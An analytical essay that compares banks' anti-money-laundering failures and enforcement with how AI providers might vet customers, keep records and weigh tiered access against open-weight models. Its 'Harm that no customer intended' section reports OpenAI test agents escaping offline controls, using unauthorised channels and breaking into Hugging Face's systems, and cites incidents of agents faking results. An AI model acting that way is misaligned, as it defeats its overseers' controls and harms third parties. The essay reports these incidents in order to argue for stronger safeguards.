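Nationwide, a British building society (a lender owned by its members), offered only personal current accounts and did not allow customers to use them for business. It knew that some did so anyway, according to *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A business account normally needs different controls, because payments that look odd for a household may be ordinary for a shop. Payment Expert's *FCA fines Nationwide £44m over long-running financial crime control failures* (2025) reports that Nationwide had no such controls, although its internal audits and risk papers repeatedly raised the issue.

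The FCA fined Nationwide £44.1 million for failings between 2016 and 2021 in how it kept customer information up to date, assessed risk and monitored payments. One customer used personal accounts to receive more than £27 million in fraudulent payments from the government's Covid furlough scheme. The tax authority recovered all but about £800,000, according to the FCA, so the fine was more than 50 times the unrecovered amount. Even when Nationwide had carried out enhanced checks, the results did not reach all of its databases, so its risk ratings and payment monitoring did not take them into account (Linklaters' *FCA fines Nationwide £44m for financial crime control failings*).

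An instructive case from 2026 concerns UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage. In December 2018 the brokerage paid FinCEN $14.5 million, partly because its software did not record who was sending or receiving foreign currency wires. It said it expected to have a new system by mid-2019. Within weeks its executives knew they would miss that date, but they did not tell FinCEN. The new system did not start running until March 2021.

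In the meantime, UBS relied on a report that staff assembled by copying data from four systems into a spreadsheet. The report covered only commodities accounts, and staff produced it quarterly at most. Shortly after the 2018 settlement, staff received instructions by internal email either to stop foreign currency payments through these accounts or to check them every month, but UBS did neither.

Staff had also connected the new system to an incomplete feed of the day's wires. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of wires never reached the system, and about 12% arrived without some details of the other party. Some wires were missing because a payments team had shortened the label "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD". UBS's monthly tests found no problems because nobody was responsible for comparing the wires in the system with the original records.

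UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 wires worth over $10.5 billion, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). FinCEN identified hundreds of suspicious transactions worth tens of millions of dollars, so most of the unmonitored money was probably harmless. The penalty was $125 million, including $48 million payable to other regulators. UBS admitted FinCEN's findings. A spokesperson called the case a "legacy matter" and said the bank had invested significantly in its controls, according to Bloomberg's *UBS to Pay $125 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2026).

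Regulators faulted UBS for its silence about the delay, separately from the delay itself. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator went further with Swedbank, which agreed to pay $50 million for withholding information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that the penalty did not cover the underlying conduct.

### What counts as fault

The regulators gave similar reasons in all of these cases, even though the failures were quite different:

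| Ground | Example | Evidence that the firm had a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking its own rules | UBS restricted payments to third parties from companies owned by a Russian oligarch, but about three-quarters of the $60 million that left one company's accounts seemingly broke the restriction | UBS had considered the accounts too risky without it |
| Growth ahead of controls | TD's assets grew much faster than its compliance spending | Managers praised the flat budget |
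| Unread warnings | A search on the same oligarch returned more than 150 articles, and UBS read the first 25 | The results were already on the screen |
| Tiers without evidence | Two people whom Monzo had expelled over financial crime had new accounts rated "No Risk Identified" | Monzo had told the FCA that it had controls to catch returning customers |
| Known gaps left open | TD did not monitor cheques | Its compliance officer knew of serious gaps in monitoring |

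Punishing a firm for breaking its own rules could encourage firms to write vaguer ones. UBS would have looked somewhat better if it had never restricted the oligarch's accounts, although his money would have moved just as freely. The legal minimum limits this incentive because it requires banks to have a policy on high-risk customers. AI providers face far fewer such requirements, so their incentive to promise little is stronger.

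The FCA objected to Monzo's growth only because the bank's staff had said it would need more information as it grew, and the bank kept growing without collecting any.

### The hindsight problem

People who know how something ended tend to think they would have predicted it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave five groups a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of the other four that a different outcome had occurred.

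People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. People who believed one of the other reported outcomes also rated that outcome as more likely, although at most one of the four could be true. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the knowledge still affected their estimates.

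In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects legal judgments. They asked some participants, acting as officials at a hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% thought the risk justified it. Other participants, acting as jurors in a trial after a flood, saw similar evidence, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A third group received the trial materials with a warning about hindsight, and 56% found negligence.

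A decision that three-quarters of people consider reasonable beforehand may look negligent to most people after an accident, and telling them to ignore the accident does little to help. The participants were not professional regulators, who have more practice at reading evidence. But regulators also choose which evidence to put in an enforcement order, and they already know that the programme failed when they choose it.

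Two UBS customers show the difference this can make. One was a retired American consultant whom UBS rated low risk in April 2021. He had worked on a project associated with a Russian oligarch under US sanctions. The press had reported the link as early as 2018, but UBS found it only shortly before prosecutors charged him in March 2022. Enhanced due diligence could have revealed the connection, as FinCEN writes, but the same is true of many low-risk customers with something to hide. Banks give low ratings so that they can skip such searches, so missing one customer doesn't show that a bank's rule for assigning those ratings was unreasonable.

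The other was a professor whom UBS rated low risk in 2008 and who moved to Russia in 2013. UBS added a Russian telephone number to his profile in 2019 but didn't notice that he had moved until 2022. Over eight years he received more than $2 million from a Russian account, his only source of funds, and 13 of his last 14 logins came from Russia. These facts are enough to show that his profile was wrong, whatever happened later. Because his rating was low, he had no regular reviews, so nothing prompted UBS to correct the rating.

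Documents written at the time are the best protection against hindsight, but investigators can still quote them selectively. Suppose a bank's staff raise 300 concerns in a year, and 297 come to nothing. If a regulator quotes only the other three, the managers who did not act on them will look reckless. To judge those managers fairly, the regulator also needs to know what the 297 looked like and whether anyone could have distinguished them from the three at the time.

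By this standard, the cases against Monzo and UBS are strong. Monzo breached a requirement that spelled out which customers to refuse, and UBS missed a date that it had itself given FinCEN. The TD case is also strong, because report after report showed the investigations backlog. But hindsight may have affected which banks were caught. Other banks may have had backlogs just as bad, but no customer like Sze to bring them to a prosecutor's attention.

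### Why approvals are rarely public

It is very hard to find a published decision that a bank's programme was reasonable even though a criminal got through. FinCEN's 2020 enforcement policy allows it to close a case without action, but that produces no order. American law also keeps examiners' findings confidential, and the secrecy of suspicious transaction reports hides part of the evidence. Banks that regulators have cleared seldom want to disclose that they had a launderer as a customer. German prosecutors closed their investigation of Deutsche Bank over the Danske case for lack of evidence, but they did not thereby approve the bank's controls.

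The nearest thing to an approval is in the Monzo notice, where the FCA accepts that opening accounts without verifying addresses was not contrary to the prevailing guidance on the UK's money laundering rules. Monzo was at fault because it had promised to serve only UK residents and could no longer tell whether its customers lived in the UK. A bank with the same process but no such promise might not have been at fault on this point.

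Banks learn from published orders what regulators punish, but not what would have been enough to comply. A cautious compliance officer will therefore tend to do more than the law requires.

### Judging effectiveness instead of paperwork

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would change how American regulators judge these programmes. They would assess separately whether a firm has established a programme properly designed for its risks and whether it maintains that programme by carrying it out "in all material respects". Under the proposal, examiners should not replace a reasonable risk assessment with their own opinion, as Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* explains. A firm with a good design and a minor lapse in practice would be at less risk of regulatory action.

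Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists FinCEN's examples of serious failures in carrying out a programme, including controls that repeatedly fail for lack of resources, risk assessments that leave higher risks uncovered, and serious problems with data. TD's failures match the first of these examples and UBS's match the last, so the new test would probably not have saved either firm.

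Under the proposal, a programme is "effective" if the firm designs it sensibly and actually runs it, whatever share of launderers it catches. This is still a better test than checking whether the right documents exist, since UBS had monthly test reports and TD had a compliance officer, and both programmes failed.

Deferring to a bank's judgement can also delay intervention. Monzo's own early review concluded, with caveats, that the bank was collecting enough information about customers. An examiner who had to respect that conclusion might have waited longer to act, though much would depend on whether the examiner also read the three later reports that contradicted it.

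Three other federal agencies proposed matching rules on the same day as FinCEN. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a proposal to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. The public could comment on the April proposals until 9 June, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the Federal Reserve's rule as a proposal. Banks were also waiting for a separate rule on how they identify customers and their beneficial owners, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026).

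British reform has focused more on who supervises firms. In October 2025 the government announced that the FCA would take over supervising lawyers, accountants and company-formation firms from more than 20 professional bodies and the tax authority, a change that required new legislation. For banks, British law already requires controls proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the business, which leaves the FCA to judge whether those controls work. It does so partly through enforcement, and by July 2025, 75 of its 130 open cases concerned financial crime (HSF Kramer (2025)).

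The FCA can also make a firm pay for an independent expert, called a skilled person, to test its controls. At Monzo, the expert read customer files, made recommendations and kept checking until the bank had met the last of them in November 2024, more than four years after the appointment. FinCEN's settlement with UBS similarly requires a consultant to test the handling of high-risk customers twice, before and after UBS makes improvements. The consultant must include some customers whom UBS rated medium or low, because the tests could otherwise miss people like the professor.

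### Records an AI provider would need

A court hearing a negligence claim against an AI provider would also know about the harm before it considered the decision to grant access. The provider's best defence would be a file that it completed beforehand. The failures at the four banks suggest what to keep:

- the access policy in force on the day of the decision, with earlier versions and the reasons for each change;
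- what the applicant claimed, what the provider checked, and which searches found nothing;
- what tests had shown about the model's capabilities and safeguards by that date;
- the tier chosen, the person or software that chose it, the reasons, and any override;
- the further checks that the provider considered and rejected, with their expected cost and benefit;
- any limits on the customer's access, with evidence that they worked;
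- later changes in the customer's use or ownership, and how soon the provider responded;
- internal warnings, including those that came to nothing, with the name of whoever decided what to do and why;
- the number of reviewers, the size of their backlog and the number of customers, month by month;
- regular comparisons of the requests that customers sent with the requests that reached the monitoring software.

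The last item would have exposed UBS's missing wires. An AI provider could have the same problem if it launched a new product and forgot to connect it to its classifiers. The classifiers would still pass every test, because the tests would cover only requests that reached the classifiers.

Suppose the penetration tester with an illustrative risk score of 3.35 received access after standard checks, and a year later used the model to break into a hospital. A jury would now see an obvious warning in the fact that her company was a month old when she applied. If the provider's file showed only the score, the provider could say little in its defence. A better file would contain the client contracts that a reviewer had confirmed, and a note that most applicants with new companies had turned out to be genuine consultants.

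The reviewer could also have recorded an estimate at the time, for instance that about one in 500 applicants like her would misuse the model. A single estimate proves little, since the reviewer might have been careless or too optimistic. But if the provider had approved 2,000 similar applicants and found four who caused harm, it could show that the estimate was about right for the misuse it knew of. The jury would then have to decide whether a risk of one in 500 was acceptable for that model, as the provider had to when it approved her.

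The provider would have to keep such a file for years, because someone may bring a claim long after the decision. A dated note that a reviewer checked a passport and two contracts is less intrusive to keep than the applicant's chat logs, and more useful for showing why the provider trusted her.

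## Where does the analogy with finance break down?

Good records help a provider show that it checked a customer sensibly, but they aren't evidence that bank-style checks are a good way to prevent harm from AI. Models differ from money in several ways that weaken the analogy, although banks share more of these problems than one might expect.

### Freezing money and recalling knowledge

A bank can freeze a suspicious $10,000 so that the account holder can't spend it, but an AI provider can't take back answers its model has already given. An attacker whose account is closed still has those answers and can copy them for other people for free.

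In practice, banks often act too late as well. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that stolen money in Thailand can move from a victim's account out of the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims take 20 hours on average to notice, according to The Tribune. FATF's report on scam compounds, sites where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud, says the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam is detected or reported are critical for freezing the money. The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action* says victims can't recover their losses once criminals have cashed the money out, moved it offshore or converted it into virtual assets.

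Some criminal networks have created their own stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an asset such as the dollar, that can resist freezing (CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026)). FATF reports that only 4% of scam victims worldwide recover their losses. Indonesia's Anti-Scam Centre blocked more than 515,000 accounts between November 2024 and May 2026 and returned about $10.9 million, or roughly $21 per blocked account.

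Both industries therefore do best when they act before a payment or a model's answer goes out. In Britain, mobile networks can warn a bank of signs of fraud while the customer is still authorising the payment. The Tribune links the use of this signal to a 41% fall in the number of people scammed, though other changes may have contributed. Similarly, a classifier can check a model's answer before the user sees it.

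Money can compensate a fraud victim but not someone who has died of poisoning. Dangerous knowledge can lose its value, however. An exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs a fix for the flaw. A vaccine could do something similar for a new pathogen, but far more slowly, so the comparison with finance works better for hacking than for biology.

### One session may be enough

Launderers usually move money through several accounts to hide its source, and each transfer gives a bank another chance to notice, but an attacker may need to use an AI model only once. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. Before such models, this work depended on a few specialists.

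Most serious attacks take more than one step, though. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network in which the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The distillation campaign against Anthropic took 16 million exchanges. Banks also have to worry about single payments, because one small transfer can fund a terrorist attack.

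But an attack with many steps does not have to take many days. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, can attempt all 32 steps in one run. AISI puts the cost of a long run at about $85 with two Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. A bank can review a launderer's payments at the end of the month and still catch the next transfer, but an AI provider may have to notice the attack during the session.

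FATF's simplified measures let a bank wait to verify a low-risk customer's identity until her payments pass a limit, because small payments can do only a little harm. This delay is not suitable for dangerous models. The first answer from a model that writes exploits, for example, could do all the harm, so the provider has to verify the user's identity before the model answers. Monitoring over weeks or months is still useful against slower misuse, such as copying a model or sharing an account.

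### The same request from a defender and an attacker

In May 2026 OpenAI showed how its models responded to the same security task at different access levels. When the user asked for code demonstrating a published flaw, GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. The same model wrote the code for a verified defender. When the user then asked to run the code against a live website, the version for verified defenders refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it.

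An attacker could type exactly the same words as an honest user. Checking identity doesn't remove this problem, because a security engineer with a valid passport may have a grudge against a former employer. Because attackers are so rare, most of the people a strict provider refuses will be honest.

Like AI developers, banks can't tell from a passport what a customer intends to do. A tile importer and a launderer may each send $50,000 to a foreign supplier, and the bank can tell them apart only by examining the business behind the payment. Identity checks still deter some crime, because the police can find a person who has shown a genuine passport. They are much less of a deterrent to someone who uses a stolen identity or lives in a country that won't prosecute.

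In cybersecurity, a provider can sometimes do better than a bank by checking permission instead of intention. OpenAI says that broader access will require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. Suppose a penetration tester wants to attack a client's website. The provider could ask the client to put a random code on the site, much as website owners prove they control a domain to get a security certificate. An outsider normally couldn't do this without having already broken in.

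When a user asks about a virus, there is no owner who could give permission, so the AI provider has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a laboratory's biosafety certificate. The provider is then in much the same position as a bank that has read an importer's invoices.

### Models that anyone can download

Someone whom OpenAI has rejected can download an open-weight model and run it where nobody monitors the requests, whereas a customer whom every bank has rejected can't easily set up their own bank.

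How much this matters depends on how far the downloadable models trail the best closed ones. AISI and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, both published estimates in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newer figure for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI has a separate one for general capability:

| Estimate | Models | Field | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
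| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

(The Chinese company Z.ai develops the GLM models.)

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that test results can overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and AISI later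 found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection.

The average lag is also a poor guide to the lag for any particular ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in cybersecurity in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim to know when open models will match them.

Even a few months of early access can be valuable to defenders. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and Mozilla's better methods for directing them. Mozilla would presumably run out of easy bugs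 well before it had worked at April's pace for six months.

A fix protects users only after they install it, and until then it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A six-month head start therefore helps a company that updates its software every week much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article in The Next Web that criticizes open release, similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

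Open developers can briefly delay public access to a model. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once the weights were public, the partners had no advantage over anyone else.

Finance also has channels without a gatekeeper, including cash and decentralised finance (DeFi), where people trade through software that may have no company in charge. FATF reports that attackers it links to North Korea stole more than $570 million in two attacks on DeFi platforms in April 2026. But thieves usually have to exchange stolen cryptocurrency for ordinary money before spending it, and the exchange or bank may then ask questions. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without ever returning to a provider.

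The most damaging objection is that customer checks can restrict access to a capability only while closed models are ahead of open ones. Once a freely downloadable model can do the same thing, the checks may still discourage casual misuse, but most of the people they stop will be honest customers who don't want to run their own model.

### Duties that banks share

A bank that applies simplified checks must still follow the law, submit to a supervisor and report to a financial intelligence unit, and FATF evaluates the whole system. Its assessors visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF). In the new round of evaluations, countries can receive a list of key actions to complete within three years (FATF).

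AI providers face much less supervision of this kind. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cybersecurity risks but leaves out open ones. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has urged companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). A bank supervisor could order an independent review. Governments can still intervene without such a system, but the June 2026 directive against Anthropic shows how blunt that intervention may be.

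The lack of shared duties also affects competition. If a bank asks for proof of ownership, its customers gain little by switching, because other banks must ask too. An AI provider that asks for more than its competitors may lose honest customers along with dishonest ones, so it has a commercial reason to ask for less.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that a shared system takes time to build, even in finance. FATF extended its standards to virtual assets in 2018, but by April 2026 only 51 of the 149 jurisdictions it had assessed were largely compliant (CNA). AI providers can sort customers into tiers without waiting for a law, but usually nobody outside the company has to agree that its checks are proportionate to the risk. In finance, a bank has to change its light checks if a supervisor finds them disproportionate.

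### Harm that no customer intended

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the controls meant to keep them offline, communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

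The test required the agents to break into pieces of software and retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some agents searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of them already had the right answer by then, but kept going to satisfy a second check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

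OpenAI says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face's account is similar. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do (Fortune (2026)).

No customer check would have prevented this, because OpenAI was running its own models and no customer was involved. Checks on Hugging Face's users wouldn't have helped much either, since the agents got in with real users' credentials that they had found exposed on the internet.

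There have been other incidents like it. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Even if a thoroughly vetted hospital gave an agent a legitimate task, the agent could attack somebody else's network.

Finance deals with this kind of problem separately from customer checks. Supervisors have other rules for faulty trading programs, for example. AI providers likewise need controls on the model itself. After the incident, OpenAI said it was isolating its test systems more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning.

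Monitoring is the part of due diligence that still applies. If a security firm has told its provider which network it may test, the provider can stop an agent that goes elsewhere, whether the firm or the model is at fault. But AI companies can also fail at monitoring in the ways banks have. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how serious it was. Nationwide had a similar problem when the results of its enhanced checks didn't reach all of its databases.

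### When a safeguard fails

A bank can enforce an account limit with simple arithmetic. If an account can hold no more than $1,000, the bank's software rejects a deposit that would bring it to $1,001. A model's safeguards depend on interpreting what a request means, so they will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic found that, with safeguards turned off, its public models could also build exploits from security fixes, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Public access to such a model is therefore safe only while its safeguards work.

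This limits what better vetting can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of passing the checks for a restricted tier and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards on the public one. If the two chances are independent and the attacker tries both, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

Cutting the chance of passing the checks to 1% would reduce this only to about 21%. Halving the chance of getting past the public safeguards would reduce it to 19%. A provider in this position should work on the safeguards first, although vetting would matter more if the restricted model could do much more harm.

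Providers can answer this objection in two ways. They can offer the most dangerous model only to the restricted tier, so that nobody else can try to bypass its safeguards. They can also fix a safeguard on a hosted model for every user at once, or withdraw the model while they fix it. Tiered access can still work after some safeguards fail if the provider finds the failures quickly, but not if it treats a customer's tier as proof that the safeguards are working.

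### What AI providers can do that banks can't

The comparison sometimes understates what an AI provider can do. A bank usually sees an amount, two names and perhaps a line of text such as "ceramic samples", so it has to guess what the customer is buying. An AI provider can examine the request and block the answer, at least when the customer isn't going through a reseller.

The provider can also change a safeguard from one request to the next. In OpenAI's example, the model gave the verified defender the demonstration code and then refused to attack a live website, though the defender's tier hadn't changed. A bank can block individual payments too, but it can't turn a suspicious payment into a harmless one. When GPT-5.5 refused the member of the public, it could still offer a program that checks for the flaw, which an honest user might have found just as useful.

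Finally, an AI provider can measure what its product can do before selling it, whereas a bank can't have money launderers test a new account before launch. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the model also completed one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a real company. Testing can also be dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation of this kind.

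### A rare disaster and many small frauds

Simplified checks make sense when the savings outweigh the extra harm they allow. In banking, that usually means accepting a few more small losses. With a very capable AI model, the harms might be much rarer but also much larger.

Suppose a bank and an AI provider each have a million customers. Each could replace its simplified checks with full ones for an extra $20 per customer, which would prevent half of the harm. All of these figures are invented:

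| | Basic bank account | Highly capable AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a customer causes harm in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Loss when it happens | $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per customer | $2 | $100 |
| Expected loss from all customers | $2 million | $100 million |
| Loss prevented by full checks, per customer | $1 | $50 |
| Extra cost of full checks, per customer | $20 | $20 |

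The bank should keep its simplified checks, because full checks would cost $20 for every $1 of loss they prevented. The AI provider should use full checks, even though each of its customers is 100,000 times less likely to cause harm than a customer of the bank.

Full checks are worth their cost when *p* × *L* × *e* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the loss, *e* is the share of harm that the checks prevent and *c* is their extra cost. To justify full checks, *p* would have to exceed 2% for the bank, but only one in 250 million for the AI provider.

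No provider can estimate *p* that precisely. If the true chance were one in a billion instead of one in 100 million, full checks would prevent only $5 of loss per customer, and simplified checks would be the better choice. The AI provider also can't check its estimate against experience as easily as the bank can. The bank would see about 1,000 cases of fraud in a year and could soon tell whether its estimate was right. If the AI provider's chance of a disaster were about 1% a year, as estimated, it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the annual chance were really 10%, it would still have a 35% chance of doing so.

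The comparison also changes when people can download a similar model. Attackers can then avoid the provider's checks, so *e* might fall from 50% to 5%. Full checks would again prevent only $5 of loss per customer, which is less than the checks cost.

A provider shouldn't ignore fraud just because each case is small, since small losses can add up. Thomson put the worldwide cost of fraud at about $500 billion a year (The Tribune), about as much as 50 disasters costing $10 billion each.

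A provider can investigate the size of the worst loss more easily than its probability, because it can test what its model is able to do. If the tests suggested that a weaker model could cause at most $1 million of damage, full checks would be worthwhile only if more than one customer in 25,000 caused that much. An AI provider can therefore defend simplified customer checks for a weak model fairly easily, as a bank can for a limited account. To defend them for a strong model, it would need better evidence than a few years without an incident.
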